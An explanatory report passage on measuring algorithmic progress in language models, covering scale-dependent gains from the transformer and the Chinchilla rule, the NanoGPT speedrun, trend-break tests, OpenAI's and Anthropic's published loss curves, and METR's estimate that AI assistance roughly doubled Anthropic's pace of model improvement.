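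The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team, which trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and data should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Later work found that Kaplan's team had erred because they tested small models, left some parameters out of the count and didn't vary a training setting with model size.

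The two rules recommend similar models at the scales Kaplan studied, but their recommendations increasingly differ at larger scales. There, a developer who follows Kaplan's rule trains too large a model on too little text, so the data term B/D^β in the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β stays large. Gundlach's team calculated the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule rather than measuring it, and assumed that the Chinchilla formula is correct and that developers had followed Kaplan's rule exactly. By the first version's figures, the gain was 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the frontier of 2023, and nearly 10 times at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

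Extending the fitted curves gives a 77-fold gain from the transformer at 2017 compute levels. The total gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is 3,360-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the logarithm of that total, which is used because the individual gains multiply. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains because they treated its advantage as a constant factor of 7.

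The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930 for the same compute and at 21,400 for 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The revision therefore halved the 2023 figure, although the small-scale measurements hardly changed. A small change in the fitted slope makes a large difference when the fit is extrapolated far beyond the measured scales.

### Why different slopes make the rate ambiguous

On a plot with logarithmic axes, the scaling law L = E + A·C^(−a) becomes a straight line with slope −a, provided that one first subtracts the floor E from the loss. Gundlach's team fitted slopes of −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM:

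log(L − E) = p − 0.093·log C (transformer with compute C)

log(L − E) = q − 0.067·log C′ (LSTM with compute C′)

Here p and q are constants. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives the LSTM compute C′ that matches a transformer trained with C:

log C′ = (0.093/0.067)·log C + constant

The ratio of the slopes is 1.39, so C′ grows as C^1.39 and the gain k = C′/C grows as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Starting from the measured gain of 7.9 at 10^15 FLOP, the two lines give:

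| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^15 | 7.9 |
| 3 × 10^16 | 9 × 10^17 | 30 |
| 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 115 |
| 10^20 | 7 × 10^22 | 690 |
| 10^22 | 4 × 10^25 | 4,100 |

The second row matches the 29-fold gain the team reports at that scale. The lower rows are extrapolations and differ somewhat from the paper's totals, which combine separate estimates for each component.

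These slopes let us calculate the apparent rate of progress in the world that Byrnes imagined, where only compute changes after the switch to the transformer. Suppose that compute grows 4.2-fold each year, about as fast as frontier budgets have grown. Each new model's gain over an LSTM then rises by a factor of 4.2^0.39, or about 1.75, every year. The saving in the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 stays at 7.9-fold. A comparison with the first transformer shows no progress, which is correct because the methods have not changed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* contains a similar calculation for a series of mixture-of-experts transformers. Its 2025 version gave growth of 63% a year relative to LSTMs and 0% relative to ordinary transformers.

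Stating a rate of algorithmic progress therefore requires a compute level and a reference algorithm as well as a period. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares two gains using the paper's first version. The gain is 21,400-fold at growing compute but 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Spread over 2017 to 2025, these gains give halving times of about 7 months and about 13 months, respectively.

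### Old and new data, old and new recipes

Gundlach's team left data out of their experiments because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Patel and Han avoided this problem by scoring their models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one public model recipe (an architecture with its optimizer and training settings). The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered partly by a trained classifier.

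The researchers trained models at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP and looked for the best balance of model size and data at each budget. At 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, they tested all 49 combinations of dataset and recipe. They then used the curves of score against compute to work out how much compute each newer dataset or recipe saved.

At 10^19 FLOP, changing from 2019 data to 2025 data gave a factor of 12.0, and changing recipes gave a factor of 3.7. The recipe factor is small partly because GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the biggest architectural change in Gundlach's analysis happened before the period began.

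The dataset and the recipe had nearly independent effects on the scores. A formula that adds one number for the dataset and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation across the grid, and the other 12% includes noise, since each combination had only one training run. The compute savings, however, did not multiply. Patel and Han compared the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair and found a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 12.0 × 3.7 = 44. The joint gain is only slightly more than the gain from data alone, so the newer recipe added little once the better data were in place. Like the retro transformer, this result is a reason not to multiply gains that researchers measured separately.

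Which data count as better also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, scored much lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the benchmarks favor ordinary English web prose. A test of programming could well have reversed the order.

Patel and Han give several reasons why the balance could be different for large models:

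- A small model has little capacity, so low-quality text is costly. A large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn what is useful.
- Strict filtering leaves less text. A large training run would have to go through it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger collection of lower average quality.
- Developers train frontier models on up to 100 times more data than the Chinchilla balance recommends, to make them cheaper to run. This makes a shortage of text more serious.
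- Small tests miss most of what better model design does for large training runs.

The experiment barely tests the effect of running out of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was large enough. The factor of 12 therefore mostly reflects the quality of the text. At the frontier, the 2019 dataset would be far too small, and newer datasets would be valuable in large part for their size. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering that supports this. In that paper, filtering helped at low compute, but the benefit shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all.

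Gundlach (2026) is more sceptical about data in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, noting that OpenAI trained GPT-2 by going over a small dataset many times, and probably with a poor balance of data and model size. Later replications needed 3 to 10 times fewer tokens, but much of that saving came from avoiding these mistakes. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, at a fixed quantity, was worth a factor of 2 to 4.

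### A public record of small improvements

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest in which many people try to improve one small model. Jordan (2024) set out the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*. Contestants train a language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on a fixed collection of web text falls to 3.28, a perplexity of about 27, and the fastest time wins. They may change almost anything except the data. The baseline, Andrej Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), took 45 minutes.

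METR (2026) analysed the 77 NanoGPT speedrun records set between May 2024 and March 2026. By March 2026 the record time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, and a post by Wang (2026) reports a further record of 77 seconds in June. The average record reduced the time by only about 4%, but a few reduced it much more. Muon, a new optimizer, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and a newly released software library for computing attention cut it from 7.2 to 5.0 minutes. Upgrading to a new version of PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, saved about a minute. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by a fifth in three months, through 16 changes that each saved roughly half a second to four seconds.

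A 31-fold speedup in 22 months is about 6.5 times a year, but most of it came from existing ideas, used directly or adapted. METR sorted the records by the origin of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software gave a factor of 6.7, ideas contestants adapted gave 3.0, and ideas they invented for the speedrun gave 1.6. The early records in particular came from catching up on five years of published research, so Gundlach spreads the gain over the period since GPT-2's release in 2019 and gets about 1.6 times a year. Nearly all of the gain came from doing fewer operations. Faster execution of the same operations contributed only about 1.1 times, although the baseline's software was already well optimised.

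It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large models. Developers have used Muon in frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, but Jordan thinks some of the other tricks are unlikely to scale. The October 2024 version of the speedrun was about 3.5 times faster than Karpathy's method on the small model, and 2.5 times cheaper when Jordan applied it to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Gundlach also found slightly larger gains in smaller models, and suspects some records depend on settings that work only at one size. No change in the speedrun has a benefit that grows with scale as strongly as the transformer's does.

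### Byrnes's accounting

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes tries to break down the headline rates of 3 or 4 times a year. Byrnes accepts that the transformer and the Chinchilla correction made a very large difference, but estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 together gave less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. That includes a factor of up to 3 from mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 from the small components in Gundlach's ablations, and perhaps 2 from newer methods such as Muon.

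This is very hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year, which would compound to 16,000 over seven years. Byrnes suspects that some of the difference is double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but multiplying that gain by the growth in chips would count the same improvement twice. Some readers objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, not one that had applied for seven years. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, accepts that this may explain part of the gap but not most of it.

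As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, Karpathy's low-cost training program. According to Karpathy's figures, quoted in Willison (2026), GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and a model trained with nanochat now beats its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73. Byrnes splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for better use of the hardware and 8 for better data. These factors are guesses, chosen to multiply to the total, but they show that training costs can fall a lot with only modest progress in the learning algorithm.

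One critic thought Byrnes had underestimated algorithms and listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach's team never tested. A member of that team replied that their paper covers only the period up to mid-2023. The critic pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two families of open models from 2023 and matched them on a common-sense test. Byrnes answered that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times more text from books. Either explanation could be right, because the developers changed data and methods together, and only a retraining experiment like Patel and Han's could separate their effects.

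### Can a few inventions look like steady progress?

The two-line example shows that they can. One way to test whether this happened is to look at progress with compute held fixed, where growth in scale can't contribute.

| Experiment | Period | Compute (FLOP) | What changed | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025 version | 2012–2023 | 10^18 | Architecture, balance of data and model size | 1.6 |
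| NanoGPT speedrun, Gundlach's analysis | 2019–2026 | Below 10^19 | Model recipe | 1.6 |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Up to 10^19 | Model recipe and data | 1.6 |

A factor of 1.6 a year corresponds to a halving time of about 18 months, compared with about 8 months in Ho and colleagues' analysis. The close agreement is partly luck, since the experiments cover different ingredients, and Gundlach calls the match between the top two rows suspicious. But all three rates are well below a factor of 3 a year, as expected if much of the measured progress came from scale. According to Byrnes, Ho has largely accepted the criticism.

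The same table counts against a stronger version of the claim, that the field had two good ideas and has relied on them since. At 1.6 times a year, methods improve 27-fold in seven years. Neither the speedrun nor Patel and Han's grid includes the switch to the transformer, so this improvement came from many smaller changes and, in the grid, from better data.

Another reader of Byrnes's post objected that if methods had stood still after 2018, a small model from 2023 would be no better than one of the same size from 2018. Ho and colleagues' dataset contains models of many sizes from each year, so their statistical fit should in principle have revealed such a standstill. In practice, the fit separates the effects of date and compute poorly. The dataset also mixes 103 transformers with 127 other models, mostly LSTMs and similar networks, so comparisons between the two groups strongly influence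 the result.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. Gundlach's team measured the transformer's growing advantage on runs of up to roughly 10^17 FLOP and extended it to 10^22, across five orders of magnitude in which nobody has trained comparable LSTMs. If the LSTM's slope were −0.075 instead of −0.067, the gain at 10^22 FLOP would be about 380 times instead of 4,100 times. The team's sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times. An earlier study by Sanderson and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 FLOP, somewhat below what the team's curves suggest.

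Better tuning could easily change the LSTM's slope, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Gundlach's team lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 by switching off dropout, a standard LSTM-era technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change how it grows. Other experiments have had mixed results. A study of speech models also found a steeper curve for transformers, while a study of machine translation found little difference between transformers and hybrids of the two designs.

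Extrapolation is also a problem for the improvements that seemed not to depend on scale. If the modern transformer had a slope of −0.093 and the retro version −0.083, the modern version's efficiency advantage would grow by a factor of 4 over five orders of magnitude of compute. Transformer slopes vary by more than that between studies. In magnitude, they range from 0.092 to 0.106 in one careful set of experiments and reach 0.154 in the original Chinchilla work, which used different data and tokenization. Mixture-of-experts models may be an improvement that does depend on scale. Gundlach's team gave them a constant factor of at most 2, but Forethought cites two later papers that estimate gains of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and 20 times at 10^20, growing with compute in both cases. If those estimates are right, scale-dependent methods would be even more important, but mixture-of-experts would be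 a third such method, whose dependence on scale small experiments had missed.

Nobody is likely to test the bottom row of the two-line table, because that would take an LSTM run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Testing the middle row would take only about 10^20 FLOP, which is a thousand times more than the team's largest experiments used but far less than training a frontier model takes.

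## Detecting a change of pace

The rates in the previous sections are averages over several years, so they can't show whether progress has recently sped up. Since 2024, analysts have reported faster improvement in benchmark scores after reasoning models appeared, in OpenAI's pretraining loss from early 2026, and in the capabilities of Anthropic's models from late 2025. All of these findings come from short, noisy series of models, in which noise is easily mistaken for an acceleration.

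### How to test for a trend break

The test compares two descriptions of the same data. In the first, a score y rises with time t along one straight line:

y = p + b·t

In the second, the line bends at a date τ, the breakpoint:

y = p + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero until τ, so the slope is b before the breakpoint and b + d after it. To fit the bent line, a computer tries every possible τ, finds the best p, b and d for each, and keeps the τ with the smallest sum of squared errors (SSE).

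The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because setting d = 0 turns it back into a straight line. An analyst therefore has to charge for the extra parameters. A common way to do so is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + k·ln n

Here n is the number of data points and k is the number of fitted parameters, which is 2 for the straight line and 4 for the bent one. The line with the lower BIC is preferred. OpenAI's loss record has 13 models, so n is 13 and the two extra parameters add 2·ln 13, or about 5.1, to the bent line's BIC. The bent line therefore has the lower BIC only if it reduces the SSE by about a third or more.

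This penalty is still too small if the analyst has already looked at the plot. Noise produces an apparent bend in almost any short series, and a search over all dates will find it. Testing ten unrelated dates, with a 5% risk of a false alarm at each, would give a 40% risk of at least one false alarm. In a real series, tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual risk is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

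To avoid mistaking noise for a change of pace, an analyst can fix the breakpoint beforehand, using an outside event such as a product launch. Without such an event, the analyst can generate thousands of artificial series that follow a straight line with realistic noise, run the same search for a break on each, and count how often adding a break improves the fit as much as it did in the real data. The analyst can also fit both the straight line and the line with a break to the early data only, then compare how well they predict the later data. If only two or three points come after the break, though, no procedure helps much.

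The two lines also don't have to meet. A one-off gain raises all later scores by the same amount without changing the slope, while a lasting acceleration makes the slope steeper. A forecaster who mistakes a one-off gain for a lasting acceleration will overestimate progress by more each year. The forecaster also can't identify the cause from the break alone, because faster growth in physical compute would bend the line just as better algorithms would.

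### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, with growth speeding up by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since the first of them, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, came out in September 2024, while other models gained 6.

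April 2024 is five months too early for reasoning models to have caused the break, but the fitting method may have shifted the date. If reasoning models brought both a jump in scores and a steeper slope, a fit whose two lines must meet will place the break before the jump. In Epoch AI's list, o1-mini scored about 4 points above the best non-reasoning model of the same month, September 2024. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, lines 4 points apart in that month would have met half a year earlier, around March 2024.

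A more careful test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It covers four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each, including a straight line, a line with one possible breakpoint chosen by BIC, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several smooth curves that steepen over time. One of the smooth curves, the hyperbola, rises to infinity at a finite date.

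To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the data up to some date, measured its errors on the models released afterwards, then added one more data point and repeated. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Finally, it checked whether dropping individual observations changed the ranking of the curves.

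On the first three measures, progress since 2023 clearly sped up rather than following a single line. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall, with reasoning models showing a jump and then a slope two to three times steeper than that of other models. A model's type determines which line it belongs to, so no breakpoint had to be chosen to fit the data. However, Epoch AI chose to divide the models this way after seeing the results, and several smooth curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures. The evidence that progress accelerated is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular shape or size of acceleration.

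**WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration**, and a single straight line fitted it best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions, which may be why newer models did not improve faster there. The analysis may also have missed an acceleration, because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

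The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. That makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have worked hard on them. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

### What reasoning training was worth

Comparing GPT-4o and o3 gives the most direct evidence that the gain came after pretraining. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their ECI scores as 127 and 149, and Epoch AI lists them at about 129 and 147, so the gap is 18 to 22 points. The models came out eleven months apart, and at the non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year, the score would have risen by 5 or 6 points in that time.

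Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimate that without reasoning training, a developer would have needed roughly ten times the training compute to get the same results. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that gain equals about two years of algorithmic progress.

The ECI allows a rough check of Ho and Berg's figure. The first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, scored about 4 and 7.5 points above the best non-reasoning models released in the same months. At 6 points a year, those gaps equal about 8 and 15 months of ordinary progress. If effective compute was growing 12-fold a year (fourfold from larger training runs and threefold from better methods), the gaps correspond to roughly 5-fold and 22-fold increases in effective compute, and Ho and Berg's figure lies between them.

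A tenfold saving in training compute overstates the total saving for a developer who also has to run the model, because reasoning models do much more computation per answer. Epoch AI warns that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at inference, and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. The trend data can't separate their effects.

A single tenfold gain explains the jump in scores, but not why they kept rising at more than twice the old rate for almost two years afterwards, unless developers kept adding compute to reinforcement learning or kept improving it. If they were mostly adding compute from a very small base, the fast rate will end when reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, because its compute can then grow only as fast as the budget does.

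### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models (models that have only been pretrained) on a fixed set of text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a line with one bend to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also plotted. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, the ratio ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on the method used to fit the trend.

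*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the figures are averages of natural logarithms. A fall of 0.022 therefore reduces perplexity by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 by about 14%. In the nine months after the break, the loss fell by about 0.12, more than in the preceding three years.

The scaling law shows why this is surprising. With K for effective compute, it reads

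L = E + A·K^(−a)

Differentiating with respect to time gives

dL/dt = −a · A·K^(−a) · (1/K)(dK/dt)

The factor A·K^(−a) is equal to L − E, the removable part of the loss. The factor (1/K)(dK/dt) is the growth rate of effective compute, G, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For tenfold growth a year, G = ln 10 = 2.3. The result is

yearly fall in loss = a · G · (L − E)

If effective compute grows steadily, the loss should fall ever more slowly, because L − E shrinks. The exponent a stays about the same if the method and the test text don't change. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, G therefore has to rise slightly more than sevenfold. Since G is a logarithm, multiplying it by seven raises the yearly growth factor to the seventh power. A developer whose effective compute had been doubling every year would need it to grow more than a hundredfold a year.

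How extreme the change was depends on a·(L − E), which varies with the test text. The table tries three values.

| a·(L − E) | Example | Yearly growth in effective compute before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | a = 0.05, L − E = 0.5 | 2.4 times | 510 times |
| 0.040 | a = 0.08, L − E = 0.5 | 1.7 times | 49 times |
| 0.065 | a = 0.10, L − E = 0.65 | 1.4 times | 11 times |

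On the top row's figures, something extraordinary happened in 2026. On the bottom row's figures, growth after the break is close to the roughly 10 times a year that forecasters assume for the whole frontier, and the unusual part is how little OpenAI's base models improved before the break.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

**A delayed scale-up** would fit the bottom row. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information largely explains the bend. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest released model in the record. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest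 training runs last three to four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one more scale-up with compute it had not yet used for pretraining.

gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, only that other explanations should have to beat it. It requires no change in the pace of research. If a laboratory makes discoveries at a steady rate but puts two years of them into one model, its loss record will be flat and then steep. The best guide to the underlying pace would then be the average over the whole period, about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the slope before the break and a third of the slope after it.

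The record offers some support. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, in February 2025, so it could already reach that loss by spending more compute 14 months before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Most of the models it released in between had smaller or cheaper base models, which flattens the line before the break. An analyst who kept only record-low losses, as Epoch AI keeps only record scores in its ECI trend, would see a large drop in early 2025, a standstill, and then another drop in 2026.

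**The test data** could exaggerate the change. It consists entirely of code from OpenAI, so a model can get better at predicting it without improving as much on other text. Raschka expects some gains in pretraining to come from decisions such as how much code to include in the training data. If OpenAI raised that share for its 2026 models, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss in general. Newer models may also have trained on code that resembles the test set.

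Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The change came about two years before the bend and can't have caused it directly. But if the new tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, the average surprise per token goes up, which would hide some of the progress between the two models. The slope before the bend would then look too flat and the ratio of 7 too large. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

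**AI-assisted research** is the explanation that would matter most, because it could keep the loss falling fast or make it fall faster still (the next section covers models of automated research). But the improvement began with GPT-5.3, in February 2026, so most of the research behind it must date from 2025 or before, when AI agents were considerably weaker. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing to them, as soon as 2027. AI assistance may well have helped with the later models in the series, but it probably didn't start the bend.

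The delayed scale-up looks like the best single explanation, though the choice of test data contributed an unknown amount. Knowing each model's training compute would settle much of the question, and Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against it. If the 2026 models lie on the old curve of loss against compute, OpenAI only used more compute, but if they lie well below it, the methods or the data improved.

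### Why capability scores show no matching break

If pretraining suddenly improved so much, benchmark scores might have started rising faster too. But Techkoll reports that a METR research note of 5 December 2026 found no break at that time in either the ECI or the METR Capability Index, the measure used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

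The earlier period shows the opposite mismatch. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's loss barely changed while its ECI score rose from 126 to 153. METR's note suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a reasoning model's long chains of thought. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even when the base model hardly improves. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from this skill up to 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, the total could have risen steadily.

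METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its full reports. It fits what is known about GPT-4o and o3. It implies that neither measure alone can reveal a change in the overall pace of algorithmic progress, because loss doesn't measure progress in post-training and a capability index can stay on a straight line while the sources of progress change.

### Anthropic's loss curve

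On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published its own loss curve in Kaplan's reply to OpenAI's proposal that developers use loss to set common limits. Techkoll reports that METR examined this curve too. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. One would expect this difference if the flat stretch was specific to OpenAI, and it makes a sudden industry-wide acceleration of research a less likely explanation for the sevenfold figure.

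Nobody can tell from the two curves which company has the better base models. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes are comparable.

These differences affect the slopes as well as the heights, because the yearly fall in the formula above depends on a and on L − E, which both vary with the test text. Two companies whose effective compute grew equally fast could therefore report quite different yearly falls in loss. One can still compare the date of any bend and the ratio between the slopes before and after it, though the ratio also depends on how well each company was doing before the bend.

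Kaplan's post is also relevant to the 2024 break. According to Techkoll, Kaplan observed that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability, as measured by the ECI and other measures, but barely changed loss.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence for a more recent acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a METR team spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, with working time equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees. The team conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

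The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and includes unreleased Anthropic models. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. As with the statistical models of the yearly rate, the choice of method adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

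When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

A modest change in a benchmark trend, such as the difference between a ratio of 1.4 and one of 1.9, can imply a large change in the pace of algorithmic progress. Suppose that the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as in the Rosetta Stone analysis, and that effective compute was growing 12-fold a year, fourfold from physical compute and threefold from better methods. If the score then rises 1.9 times as fast, effective compute must be growing by a factor of 12^1.9, or about 112, a year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration,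 as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). If physical compute still grew fourfold, better methods must have contributed a factor of 28 a year instead of 3. With a ratio of 1.4, their contribution would be about 8, and with 1.1 it would be about 4. These figures depend on the assumed straight-line relationship between score and log compute.

The shape of the break is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, a more capable class of model that Anthropic introduced in 2026, with no change in the slope. The unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's published data points and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches them well. The ratio was 1.69 when the steeper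 slope started ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to affect research.

dprkay's guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. But dprkay also warns that the error bars are very wide and the pattern could be noise. Since test designers respond to the latest models and developers respond to the latest tests, a benchmark index may even tend to form straight lines whatever the true pace is.

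### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, that share would mean AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI's help the pace would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

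Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish those conclusions. It adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. Readers know that stronger evidence exists but not whether they would interpret it as METR did. dprkay notes that one Anthropic researcher quoted in the report favors a non-AI explanation, which is redacted. Of the eleven researchers quoted, two mentioned hiring as one of the biggest factors.

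Anthropic's own estimate was similar. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

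These figures were higher than some informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. When a result contradicts an earlier forecast, it is at least less likely that analysts saw a break because they were looking for one.

### The same speedup, a year later?

Another explanation for the acceleration does not depend on help from AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, breaks the ECI trend down by company. On this reading, the 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but had a similar break in late 2025, when the slope suddenly doubled, with a roughly straight line before and after.

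The frontier is not moving four times as fast as it was before 2024, as it would be if reasoning models had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025. Each company appears to have had only one doubling. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that the second break may be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving later at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

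Epoch AI's scores for public models broadly support the description. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026, a ratio of 1.7. The June record still stood in late July, and measuring to that point lowers the ratio to 1.5. OpenAI's best score rose by about 15 points a year from September 2024 to December 2025. Its rate after that was 18 points a year measured to April 2026 but 12 measured to July, so OpenAI shows no clear second break. One might expect such a break if AI assistance were speeding up every leading laboratory.

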